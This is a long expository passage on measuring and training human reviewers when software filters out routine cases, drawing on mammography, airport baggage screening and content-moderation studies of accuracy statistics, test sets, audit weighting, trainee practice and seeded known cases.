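Reviewers' accuracy is more useful when compared with the software's accuracy on the same cases. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show that sending a set of cases to people raises overall accuracy only if people are right more often on that set than the software is. Their software predicted whether a river would be too warm for salmon. It was right on 92.7% of all days and about 93% of the days it deferred, many of which it deferred only because missing a warm day would have serious consequences. Simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy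 lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, and those with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. Reviewers who are right on 75% of a filtered queue therefore raise overall accuracy if the software would have been right on 60% of those cases, and lower it if the software would have been right on 80%. An organisation that cares mostly about avoiding misses might still accept lower overall accuracy.

### The spectrum effect

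Medical researchers call this kind of problem the *spectrum effect*. Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out in 1978 that studies can misrepresent how a diagnostic test performs in practice if they include too narrow a range of sick or healthy people. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either clearly pregnant or a friend or relative who probably isn't, so the test looks more accurate than it would in the wider community, which includes women in the earliest stages of pregnancy.

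The sensitivity and specificity of a test or a reader depend on how many cases are borderline, though people often treat them as fixed because prevalence doesn't appear in their formulas. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a disease that people have if some trait, such as blood sugar, is above a cut-off, and a test that measures the trait with some error. In both of their simulated populations, 20% of people were ill. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when the trait followed a single bell curve, with many people near the cut-off, compared with 98% and 99% when the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated groups. Software that removes the clear cases makes a queue more like the first population.

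### Agreement between reviewers

If nobody knows the right answers, an organisation can still measure how often two reviewers agree. The most common statistic for this is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance, given how often each of them says "yes":

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of cases at any prevalence. At 50% prevalence, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. At 5% prevalence, both say "no" so often that chance agreement is 76%, and kappa falls to 0.25.

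Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) compared kappa with three other measures of agreement in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*. They used data from 401,682 women in the English CO-OPS trial whose mammograms two people had read independently. The first measure was simple percentage agreement. The second, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa), sets chance agreement at 50%, so it equals twice the percentage agreement minus one. The third, Gwet's agreement coefficient, assumes less chance agreement when one answer is rare.

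The first two columns of the table show their results, with a last row calculated from their counts. The final column shows what would happen to the later screenings if software removed 200,000 of the women whom neither reader recalled and every other decision stayed the same.

| | First screening | Later screenings | Later screenings, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 93.6% | 97.2% | 92.4% |
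| PABAK | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Gwet's coefficient | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Chance that the other reader agrees with a recall | 65% | 63% | 63% |

Readers can compare later mammograms with earlier ones, so Quinn and colleagues expected better agreement at later screenings. Every measure except kappa showed this improvement. Kappa was also higher for women with cancer than for women without it, although readers agreed less often about the women with cancer. Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening and for comparisons in which prevalence varies.

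The alternatives have a similar weakness, though. Percentage agreement and PABAK tend to rise when both readers recall fewer women. At later screenings, readers disagreed about fewer women overall, but when one reader wanted to recall a woman, the other was no more likely to agree than at first screenings. In the filtered column, PABAK falls further than kappa even though no reader has changed a decision. The chance of agreeing with a recall stays at 63% there, but it also varies with prevalence. For the two reviewers in the earlier example, it is 82% at 50% prevalence and 36% at 5%, where most of their "yes" answers are false alarms.

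None of these statistics allows a fair comparison between filtered and unfiltered queues. To find out whether reviewers have become less consistent, an organisation needs to have them judge the same cases before and after the change.

### When a threshold shift looks like lost skill

Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged only if the evidence for targets and non-targets is equally spread out. The Karolinska experiment, in which radiologists read a list with 50% cancers, shows how much this assumption matters. With the standard formulas, d′ was about 2.4 and c about 0.9 in the original screening, compared with 1.3 and −0.2 on the enriched list. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the radiologists reading the enriched list were much more liberal and also much worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

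Some of that apparent loss of skill probably comes from the formula for d′. Targets range from obvious to nearly invisible, so the evidence for them tends to vary more than the evidence for non-targets. The *slope*, s, is the standard deviation for non-targets divided by the standard deviation for targets. If s is 0.6 and a reviewer lowers their cut-off by one non-target standard deviation, z(F) rises by 1 but z(H) rises by only 0.6. As a result, d′, which is z(H) − z(F), falls by 0.4, although the reviewer can distinguish the cases as well as before. Raising the cut-off by one non-target standard deviation would instead increase d′ by 0.4, which could hide a real loss of skill.

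Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, demonstrated this with professional airport screeners. In some blocks, the screeners worked as usual. In others, they were to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 of 31 screeners who then rejected more bags, the hit rate for familiar threats rose from 79% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 9% to 25%. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, even though they took longer over each image and looked at the threats about as often. A measure that allows for unequal spread barely changed, from 2.03 to 2.08:

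d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Sterchi and colleagues used a slope of 0.6, based on earlier experiments that varied prevalence. In a second experiment, they estimated the slope from the confidence ratings of 122 screeners and got an average of 0.54.

With a slope of 0.6, d_a in the Karolinska data falls from about 1.9 to 1.4, which is half the fall in d′. The fall would disappear only if the slope were about 0.35, meaning that the evidence for cancers varied nearly three times as much as the evidence for healthy breasts. This is possible, because the cancers included some that doctors diagnosed up to two years after the mammogram, and a few of those may have been invisible at the time. But the lack of earlier mammograms could also have made the radiologists less accurate.

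In the Boston study, where radiologists were stricter in the clinic than in the laboratory, the same correction makes the drop in accuracy in the clinic larger. d_a falls from about 1.9 to 1.2, while d′ falls from 1.8 to 1.4. The correction also complicates the finding by Caruso and colleagues that d′ hardly changes on average when targets become rare. If slopes were near 0.6 in most of those experiments, the stricter thresholds should have raised d′, so accuracy could have fallen somewhat even though d′ was stable.

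An analyst can't assume a slope of 0.6 everywhere. Sterchi and colleagues expect it to be closer to 1 when targets are very hard to detect, and they cite one baggage study whose results imply a slope above 1. If only hit and false-alarm rates are available, they advise reporting d_a with a slope of 0.5 alongside d′. If the two measures lead to different conclusions, the analyst can't tell from the data whether skill has changed.

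Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, estimate the slope from response times, which are easier to collect than confidence ratings. Their method treats a fast "yes" as a sign of stronger evidence than a slow one. Across 11 datasets from simple visual tasks, average d_a was 1.36 with response times and 1.43 with confidence ratings, while d′ averaged about 1.85 and was most inflated for the strictest observers. Many review systems could log response times without interrupting reviewers. But in content moderation, a slow answer may only mean that the video was long, so confidence ratings are probably safer.

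### Test sets and the laboratory effect

Giving reviewers the same test before and after a filter is added holds difficulty constant, but the test cases have to be hard enough to reveal differences between people. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied airports that project fake threats into X-ray images during normal work. With an easy set of threats, nearly all screeners did well, and their hit rates on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 after seven months. With a harder set, in which each threat always appeared in the same position in the same bag, the correlation was above 0.9 after six months. The two sets were used with different screeners at different kinds of checkpoint, but the easy set clearly couldn't rank people reliably.

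Reviewers can also perform differently on a test than at work. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos, Cohen and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had already judged in the clinic. The radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another there. This seems to conflict with the Boston study, where radiologists found more cancers in the laboratory. But Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists in the 2008 study had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic.

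Soh and colleagues kept the information available in the test as similar as possible to what readers had in the clinic. Ten expert readers each reread about 200 of their own past cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between their test answers and their clinical decisions was 0.72–0.73 when they could see earlier mammograms and 0.69 when they couldn't. Five other readers took one of the tests twice, and agreement between their two sets of answers was 0.77. Test answers therefore matched clinical decisions nearly as closely as they matched answers from a repeat of the same test.

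Sensitivity tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, though not significantly. The choice of cases could explain the difference. The researchers aimed to show each reader ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, so clinical sensitivity on these cases was about 50% by design. A reader who normally finds most cancers would probably do better on a second attempt, even with the same skill and threshold.

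Test scores may poorly predict which individuals do best at work. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation between screening mammography interpretive performance on a test set and performance*, compared 83 American radiologists' test scores with their performance at work. Over all the tests, the correlation was about 0.15 for both sensitivity and specificity. For tests with only 15 cancers, many of them subtle, it rose to 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity, judged against expert opinion.

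Random error could explain much of this weak correlation. The radiologists with enough cases to estimate clinical sensitivity had seen an average of only 26 cancers each in three years. Suppose their true sensitivities had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Sensitivities measured on a test with 15 cancers and a clinical record with 26 would then correlate at only about 0.43, even if skill carried over perfectly. Random error doesn't explain why tests with 30 cancers gave correlations near zero, but the sensitivity comparison for those tests included only 26 radiologists.

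Moving the test into the workplace may not help much. *Radiologist Self-training* reports that Australian radiologists performed about equally well on the same programme's test sets at workshops and in their own clinics. In both places, they knew they were being tested. A fixed test is therefore better for tracking whether a group's performance has changed than for predicting how many targets a particular person will miss at work.

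### Estimating skill and difficulty together

Reviewers on a live queue rarely judge identical cases. *Item-response models*, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions, can adjust for this. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each reviewer a skill and each case a difficulty on the same scale:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(skill − difficulty)))

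The reviewer at the start of this section got 98% of easy cases right, which corresponds to a gap of 3.9 between skill and difficulty, and 75% of hard cases right, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1. The hard cases are therefore 2.8 units more difficult. A colleague who has worked only on the filtered queue and gets 85% right has a gap of 1.7. The model predicts that this colleague would get 98.9% of easy cases right, and so would score about 96% on the old mix.

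The calculation works only if the reviewers' cases overlap, directly or through other reviewers. If one team sees only the filtered queue and another sees only unfiltered cases, the model can't separate the effect of a weak team from that of a difficult queue. Sending a few hundred cases to both teams would create the needed overlap.

A single skill score would also combine skill with willingness to report. A reviewer who reports very readily will score very well on targets and poorly on non-targets, so the model should estimate performance on the two separately. The model also can't identify the right answers by itself if most reviewers make the same mistake.

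### Weighting an audit back to the full set

An organisation may also want to know how well the software and reviewers together perform on all incoming cases. To find out, it has to check a sample of each kind of case and weight each checked case by the number of cases it represents. If auditors check one in ten cases of a particular kind, each checked case counts ten times.

Skipping this step can be very misleading. Suppose a moderator judges 200 violations and 1,800 harmless posts, and removes 150 of the violations and 90 of the harmless posts. Auditors recheck all 240 removals but only 10% of the posts left up, and find 5 of the 50 missed violations.

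| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audited posts, unweighted | 97% | 34% |
| Audited posts, weighted | 75% | 5% |

In the unweighted figures, a rather cautious moderator looks extremely liberal. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman list this problem as *partial verification bias*. It also occurs in medicine, where patients who test positive are more likely to get the follow-up test that reveals whether they are ill.

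Auditors also need to check the cases that software settled, and weighting can't make up for a tiny sample of them. In the earlier example of a filter that clears obvious negatives, 30 of the 79,230 cleared cases contain a target. An audit of 1% of them would find no targets about 74% of the time. To find ten, auditors would have to check around 26,000 cases. They could reduce that number by checking a larger share of the cases that scored just below the threshold, where missed targets are most likely, and giving each of those cases less weight.

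### When the right answer is disputed

Errors in the reference labels distort measured accuracy more on a filtered queue, because ambiguous cases make up more of it. If a reviewer is right on 90% of hard cases but 10% of the labels are wrong, and the errors are independent, the reviewer will match the labels only 82% of the time.

A panel of experts can provide better labels. For their mammography tests, Miglioretti and colleagues had three specialists decide whether to recall each woman, without knowing whether she had cancer. At least two had to agree, and the panel discussed the remaining cases at a meeting. Their decisions gave the researchers a second standard, *appropriate recall*. Some harmless shadows look suspicious enough to need another test, and a radiologist who recalls a woman because of one has arguably made no mistake.

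If each expert is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer from a panel of three will be right about 90% of the time. But experts who misread the rule in the same way won't correct each other. Experts should judge cases without seeing the reviewer's answer or the software's score, which could sway them. When the panel splits two to one because the rule is vague, counting the minority answer as an error makes a policy problem look like poor reviewing. It is fairer to report accuracy on unanimous cases separately.

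### How many known targets are enough?

To estimate a hit rate, H, within five percentage points with 95% confidence, an organisation needs about

n = 1.96² × H × (1 − H) / 0.05²

known targets. That is 139 if the hit rate is 90%, 246 if it is 80%, and 385 if it is 50%. Non-targets don't count towards the total, so the number of cases a reviewer must judge depends heavily on the filter. The table uses the same three filters as before and a hit rate of 80%.

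| Filter | Prevalence | Cases needed to reach 246 targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 24,600 |
| Clears obvious negatives | 4.7% | about 5,300 |
| Acts on obvious positives | 0.4% | about 61,100 |
| Does both | 1.8% | about 13,300 |

These numbers are for one reviewer, and someone has to establish the right answer for every case. A radiologist who sees 26 cancers in three years would need 28 years to see enough of them. After three years, the margin of error would still be about 15 percentage points either way. Seeding, which a later section covers, can supply known targets much faster.

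Detecting a change takes more data than estimating a single rate. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a hit rate has fallen from 80% to 75%, an organisation needs about 1,100 targets before the change and another 1,100 after it. Pooling a team's results makes this feasible, but the reviewers should judge different targets. If 20 reviewers judge the same 50 targets, they produce 1,000 answers, but those answers mostly show how the team handles those 50 cases.

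## Training new reviewers when routine cases no longer reach them

New reviewers have traditionally learned by reviewing simple live cases while senior colleagues handled the hard ones. If software settles the simple cases, a newcomer's first case may be one that the software couldn't resolve. The organisation also loses training that used to cost almost nothing, because someone had to review the simple cases anyway.

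Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes a similar loss in surgery, based on two years of observation at five sites and interviews at 13 US teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the lead surgeon needs extra hands, so trainees start with small tasks and take on more as they improve. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control all the instruments from a console, which makes the trainee's help optional. Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot. They did so by specialising early, rehearsing outside the operating room, and operating near the limits of their ability with little supervision, all of which went against hospital norms or policy.

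Unlike the robot, which left trainees with too little to do, a filter leaves them plenty of work, but it may be too hard. In both cases, trainees lose practice as a side effect of a change made for other reasons. Established experts losing skill is a different problem. This may have happened to Polish doctors who found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI after they had started using it in others (Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

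There is less evidence about trainees in review work. Writing for the manufacturer Smiths Detection, Simpson says in *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation* that AI now settles most routine screening decisions in many airport operations, and that screeners are increasingly needed only when the system is uncertain. This description fits hold baggage better than cabin bags, where showing screeners only the images that trigger an alarm is still new.

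*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a 2026 opinion piece by the breast specialist Pesapane, lists nine skills for residents, including forming an opinion before opening the AI's output and recording every disagreement with it. He notes that none of the nine is about finding the cancer. But residents can't form a useful independent opinion until they have learned what cancer and healthy tissue look like, so this syllabus can only supplement ordinary training.

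### What routine cases teach

Routine cases show trainees how much normal cases vary. In *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (Boutis, Cano and colleagues, 2016), 130 people, mostly medical students, judged X-rays of children's ankles. They were right on 76% of the normal X-rays and 52% of the abnormal ones, where a correct answer also required marking the right spot. But some normal X-rays were among the hardest, particularly those of younger children and those with an extra centre of bone growth, which a novice might mistake for a fracture.

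A filter removes some kinds of normal case more than others. Suppose one in 200 normal images has an odd but harmless feature, and the software clears 80% of normal images but none with that feature. The feature then appears in one in 40 of the normal images that remain. A trainee has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once within about 120 normal images, compared with about 600 without the filter. Trainees on a filtered queue may therefore see unusual normal cases sooner, but without the ordinary ones to compare them with.

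Boutis and colleagues suggest giving novices a high proportion of normal cases, and more experienced learners mostly abnormal cases with a few difficult normal ones. When automation removes the obvious negatives, the remaining queue is closer to the mix suggested for experienced learners, but new reviewers may now have to start with it.

Practice with normal cases can also reduce false alarms and make people faster. In Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, ten novices looked for three kinds of lesion in 2,000 lung images, half of them normal. Between the first and last of four sessions, their false-alarm rate fell from 9% to 2%, and their average time on a normal image fell from 1.2 seconds to 0.85. Their miss rate stayed at about 5%. The same normal images appeared in every session, but memory for them can't explain the whole improvement,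 because false alarms halved within the first session, before any of those images had repeated.

Nakashima and colleagues think the novices learned what a healthy lung looks like and needed both normal and abnormal images to do so. In an earlier experiment with simulated baggage, practice mainly reduced misses instead. One proposed reason is that lungs have a fixed layout, so anything out of place stands out, while a suitcase can contain objects in any arrangement. Social media posts are probably more like suitcases, so new moderators may gain more from seeing many violations than many harmless posts.

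Routine cases with known outcomes also help trainees learn when to trust their own judgement. In the ankle study, participants were "definitely" sure of their answer on 30% of normal cases and 34% of abnormal ones, though they were right much more often on the normal ones. Health Imaging's *Mammography interpretation difficulty affects more than number of errors* reports that radiology residents raised more false alarms on mammograms they found difficult, but missed more cancers on those that experts considered difficult. A trainee who asks for help only when a case feels hard may therefore not ask about the cancers they are most likely to miss.

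### When starting with easy examples helps

Trainees may also learn from clear targets which features matter. Pashler and Mozer (2012), in *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?*, tested this in seven experiments with students. One group practised a fine distinction from the start, while the other began with an exaggerated version that became harder, a method called *fading*. Both groups did 480 practice trials with feedback, then 160 test trials at the hard level without feedback.

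The first three experiments used tones or lines that differed only in length, and students knew what to judge. The others used cartoon "demons" that varied in several ways, only one of which determined the category.

| What students had to distinguish | Test accuracy of the easy-first group, compared with the hard-only group | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tones | 2 points higher | 0.20 |
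| Length of lines, difficulty adjusted to performance | 3 points lower | −0.47 |
| Length of lines, fixed schedule | 1 point higher | 0.10 |
| Demons, small difference in horn height | 20 points higher | 2.58 |
| Demons, larger difference in horn height | 31 points higher | 1.95 |
| Demons, small difference, students told about horns halfway through | 6 points lower | −0.36 |
| Demons, difference in colour saturation | 10 points higher | 1.64 |

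Starting with easy examples helped significantly only in the three experiments where students had to discover the relevant feature themselves. With the small difference in horn height, the hard-only group scored 49% on the test, no better than guessing. When students learned from a message halfway through practice that horn height was the relevant feature, the hard-only group scored 75%. The easy-first group had scored 69% without the message, so one sentence of instruction was at least as useful as hundreds of easier examples.

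Pashler and Mozer's preferred explanation is that people keep rough track of how strongly each feature correlates with the category. If the two categories are equally common and their averages on a feature are g standard deviations apart, as the learner perceives them, the correlation is

r = g / √(g² + 4)

An irrelevant feature will also show some correlation by chance, typically about 1/√n after n cases. On hard cases with a g of 0.4, r is about 0.2, and a learner would need about 230 cases before r was three times the typical chance correlation. On easy cases with a g of 2, r is about 0.7, and 18 cases would be enough. This calculation assumes perfect memory, so real trainees would need more cases, but it suggests that learners can identify a relevant feature much sooner from easy cases.

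A good explanation may replace many easy examples when a moderation rule depends on something easy to state, such as whether a post gives a home address. It will help less with sarcasm or a faint shadow on a mammogram, because even experts may struggle to say exactly what they are looking for. The colour experiment is the closest to these harder cases, since saturation is also difficult to put into words. Fading helped there, but accuracy in the easy-first group fell from 68% to 57% during the test, when students no longer got feedback.

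### Mammograms and skin lesions

Results with real medical images are more mixed. Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, taught people to classify mammograms as normal or tumorous. One group received *idealised* training, practising only on relatively unambiguous images, while the other practised on a representative range. The first group was more accurate on a test with a range of images, but it had trouble with images very unlike those it had practised on.

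Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, report that idealised training helped with new images of easy and medium difficulty. Neither kind of training carried over to hard images. Idealised training therefore helped most with the kind of case a filter would remove, although people and software don't always find the same cases easy.

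Roads and colleagues then used images of skin lesions to test the order of training. To rate the difficulty of 237 images, they first had 112 people pick out images that looked alike. They calculated the ease of each image by dividing its similarity to others in its own category by its similarity to all the other images. The hard images averaged a little under 0.5, so they looked about as much like the wrong category as the right one.

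Sixty-two students learned to tell melanomas from harmless lesions in 384 trials with feedback. Half went from easy images to medium and then hard ones, and the others went in the opposite order. Both groups saw the same images in the middle session, and those who had started with easy images did much better in it, by 1.15 standard deviations in d′. After training, both groups had improved on a test of new images, with no significant difference between them, though a study of this size could have missed a moderate difference.

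Two weeks later, the easy-first group had forgotten less than the hard-first group about easy images (by 0.62 standard deviations) and medium ones (0.77), and slightly, but not significantly, more about hard ones. Recency could explain some of this, since the hard-first group had practised easy images just before the first test and so had more recent knowledge of them to lose. But it doesn't explain the largest difference, which was on medium images, because both groups had practised those in the middle session.

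Every student in this experiment eventually saw easy images, so the final test can't show how someone would do without them. The middle session is better evidence, because until then the hard-first group had practised with feedback only on hard images, though both groups had seen some easy ones in a test before training. Its result suggests that a newcomer who starts on a filtered queue will learn more slowly, at least at first.

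Training on hard cases may also leave people unprepared for easy ones. Davies, Roling and colleagues (1996), in *Design of training schedules for medical-image readers*, had people look for holes in X-rays of plastic blocks. Four days of practice with easy images improved performance on difficult ones on the fifth day, but practice with difficult images didn't improve performance on easy ones. This would be a problem if the software failed and reviewers had to handle every case.

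In other experiments, people learned better when they started with hard cases. Roads and colleagues describe one by Spiering and Ashby, in which people sorted striped patterns by a combination of stripe width and orientation. Those who began with hard patterns learned faster and did better on new ones, possibly because a simple rule based on one feature is good enough for easy patterns. A moderator trained only on blatant hate speech could similarly learn to look for slurs, and then remove posts that merely quote them. Easy cases are therefore most useful as a short introduction, followed by harder cases before a simple rule becomes a habit.

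### How many cases a trainee needs

None of these experiments establishes a minimum number of normal images, and adding more doesn't always help. Boutis and colleagues cite research in which trainees who practised with a higher proportion of normal cases missed more fractures, and the best mix was 50–70% abnormal. Practice also affects how common people expect targets to be. A trainee who moves from such a mix to a queue where 2% of cases contain targets may need time, or an explicit warning, to adjust.

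Radiologists' training often has the opposite bias. In *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, one radiologist says that academic training doesn't normally teach people to read normal cases. Radiologists learn much of this at work. According to *Radiology resident mammography training*, new radiologists without specialist training in breast imaging learn quickly in their first few years of practice and much more slowly afterwards. If software removes most normal mammograms, new radiologists will see fewer of them during the years when they learn most.

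Annual reading volume seems to matter more than years in the job. AuntMinnie's *Volume trumps experience when reading mammograms* describes a comparison of American and Australian radiologists by Suleiman and colleagues. Those who read more cases a year did better on a test set, while those with more years of experience didn't necessarily. The study was small, and the two countries organise the work differently. Radiologists who are good at reading mammograms may also choose to read more of them, so the result doesn't establish that reading more would improve everyone. It also doesn't separate the value of reading normal cases from that of reading cancers, which an operator would need to know before filtering out either.

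### Ways to replace the lost practice

An organisation can train new reviewers on old cases with known outcomes, simulated cases, or cases that the software has already settled, or it can pair them with a senior colleague to review live cases. The table gives rough estimates of the expert time each option takes for 20 trainees, based on an expert needing 30 seconds to judge a case and paired review taking an hour a day for six weeks.

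| Option | Expert time for 20 trainees | Evidence that it teaches people |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of 505 cases, each judged by five experts | 21 hours, once | Experiments with novices, and test results from working radiologists |
| Simulated cases | Depends on how hard they are to make | Experiments with novices |
| Stream of automatically settled cases, with 200 checked by three experts | 5 hours per batch | Indirect, from experiments on easy examples |
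| Paired review of live cases | 600 hours | Long use in apprenticeships, but few controlled comparisons |

The archive in the table is based on Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*. They taught 90 people with no medical training to grade fat in the liver from ultrasound images, on a scale from 1 to 7. After 400 practice cases with immediate feedback, which took about an hour including the tests, the average error had fallen by about 0.7 of a grade, or 1.44 standard deviations. Most of the learning happened in the first 100 cases. The novices were still about 0.4 of a grade worse than experts. In another experiment, with 200 people, adding annotations to the feedback or presenting the training in steps made little difference. An organisation can therefore start with simple practice and feedback before paying for anything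 more elaborate.

Curating an archive of training cases can make it too easy. Marris and colleagues discarded 119 of their 505 cases (24%) because at least one expert disagreed too much with the average grade. This makes the feedback more reliable but removes the kind of ambiguous case that fills a filtered queue. Trainees need some of those cases too, with an explanation of why experts disagree instead of a mark for right or wrong.

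Good results on an archive may also overstate a trainee's readiness. *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes* (Hardy, Flintham and Snaith, 2016) found that radiographers' sensitivity was 87.1% on a bank of images with many abnormalities and 78.5% on one that matched their clinical workload. Some learning also fades quickly. In a thesis by Raat, novices who had learned from feedback on mammograms had no significant improvement left after 7 to 10 days.

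The evidence is more encouraging for working readers. *Look how far we have come* describes BREAST, an online archive of mammogram test sets used in Australia and New Zealand for more than a decade. Among regular users, 83% of radiologists and all trainees got better at finding lesions. Regular users may be unusually motivated, and people tend to improve at any test they take repeatedly. But another study linked improvement on the test sets to better results in clinical audits. Archives can also target particular weaknesses. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* (Trieu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) studied a training set with immediate feedback for radiologists from a population that tended to miss star-shaped lesions.

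Simulation is most useful for targets too rare to collect. Nakashima and colleagues made 1,000 abnormal lung images by inserting lesions into healthy scans. Designers can also exaggerate a feature for beginners, as in the demon experiments, but only if they know which feature matters. For tasks that depend on many subtle cues, Pashler and Mozer suggest ranking real cases by how accurately a panel of people classifies them.

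Automatically settled cases are easy to supply for training because the software produces new ones every day, including clear examples of whatever is currently common. But the software's decisions aren't all equally reliable as answers. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, only 0.04% of the cases the filter cleared contained a target, but one in seven of those it acted on as positive was harmless, so experts should check the positives before trainees learn from them. The operator also shouldn't rely on the software's confidence alone to order the cases from easy to hard, because it can be a poor guide to what people find hard. Past trainees' errors would be a better guide.

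Such a stream keeps practice separate from live decisions, unlike mixing known cases into the working queue, which the next section covers. It also shows new reviewers the full range of cases before they move to the filtered queue. Range-frequency theory predicts that without this exposure, they would judge each case against the unusual set in that queue.

Paired review is by far the most expensive option, but it can teach trainees about cases with no agreed answer, because a senior reviewer can explain how they weighed the evidence or interpreted the rule. Both should record a decision before seeing the other's, or the trainee may just agree. The senior reviewer should also choose some of the cases they discuss, since trainees may not recognise the ones they are getting wrong. To save time, the pair could discuss only their disagreements and a small sample of the other cases. If they disagree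 on 20 of 100 cases and sample ten others, they would discuss 30 cases instead of 100.

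## Adding easy or known cases back into the queue

Besides giving reviewers practice outside the live queue, an operator can add clear targets from an archive to the queue, or harmless cases that the software has already cleared. *Seeding* means placing cases with known answers in a live queue. It can make reviewers more or less willing to report targets, depending on which cases the operator adds and whether reviewers get feedback on them.

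### Short blocks of practice

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, a series of short practice blocks. Volunteers searched 1,000 simulated baggage X-rays without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The experimenters inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half had a target and volunteers learned whether each answer was right. Their miss rate was then no higher for rare targets than for common ones. They also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stayed about the same, so the blocks had mainly lowered their threshold for reporting a target.

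Giving feedback only in the blocks was important. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people used these blocks to estimate how common targets were, then expected the same frequency in the images without feedback.

Practice blocks raised d′ as well in two later studies of professionals, one of cytologists and the 2013 study of new airport officers. A more liberal threshold alone is unlikely to explain this, since it tends to lower d′ when the evidence for targets is more spread out than the evidence for non-targets. Chen and Howe think the blocks improve discriminability only in tasks where low prevalence had reduced it.

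It's unclear how often people need a block of practice images. Chen and Howe expected the effect to fade within a few dozen cases, but the carry-over Wolfe found with skin lesions lasted more than two hours. The 2007 volunteers judged 40 practice images for every 100 ordinary ones, which is 40% extra work. If a single block of 40 at the start of a 1,000-case shift were enough, the extra work would be 4%.

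The practice targets also have to resemble the ones reviewers miss. In another of the 2007 experiments, including a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Practice on obvious spam may therefore do little to help a moderator who is missing threats.

### Fake threats on a live X-ray screen

Airports mix known cases into screeners' work throughout the day. *Threat image projection* (TIP) inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain that the screener gets a message after finding or missing a fake threat, and after reporting a threat when the system had not inserted one.

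In 1996 the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to test this on a setup very close to a filtered queue. The CTX 5000 scanner automatically cleared bags that raised no alarm, and operators judged only the bags it flagged. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, expected these operators to get worse over time. They would almost never see a bomb, and nearly every bag they reported would turn out to be harmless, discouraging them from reporting others.

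Newly trained operators in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila were to take a test, work for eight hours without fakes and two weeks with them, and then take a second test. To meet the minimum standard, the second score had to be about as good as the first. The system could also insert harmless bags with false alarms, so an operator who noticed that an image was artificial couldn't assume it showed a bomb. The plan had no comparison group working the same two weeks without fakes, so a stable or improved score could have come from ordinary practice. The document contains no results, so it shows what the agency expected, not whether the fakes worked.

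Three years later, government auditors found that some operators had obtained supervisors' passwords and were switching the fakes off or changing their frequency. Stefani (1999), in *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment*, describes one airport where operators had changed the rate from one fake in 50 bags to one in three and removed the random variation, so they could predict exactly when the next fake would appear. Mead (2001), in *Deployment and Use of Security Technology*, adds that the agency had not decided what share of fakes a screener should find. Mead also recalls an earlier audit in which operators often failed to identify threats that the scanner could identify.

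The aviation agency described one fake per 100 bags as typical. If a scanner flags 20 of every 100 bags and the screener sees only those plus the fake, the fake is one of 21 images, or nearly 5%. If the filter improves and flags fewer bags, but fakes are still added at one per 100 scanned bags, fakes will make up a larger share of what the screener sees.

A high rate of fakes also uses up the image library sooner. The scanners had a library of 1,600 fakes and, according to Mead, screened an average of 350 bags a day. At one fake per 100 bags, the library would last about 15 months before images had to repeat. At one in eight, the rate Stefani found on one busy machine, it would last at most five weeks.

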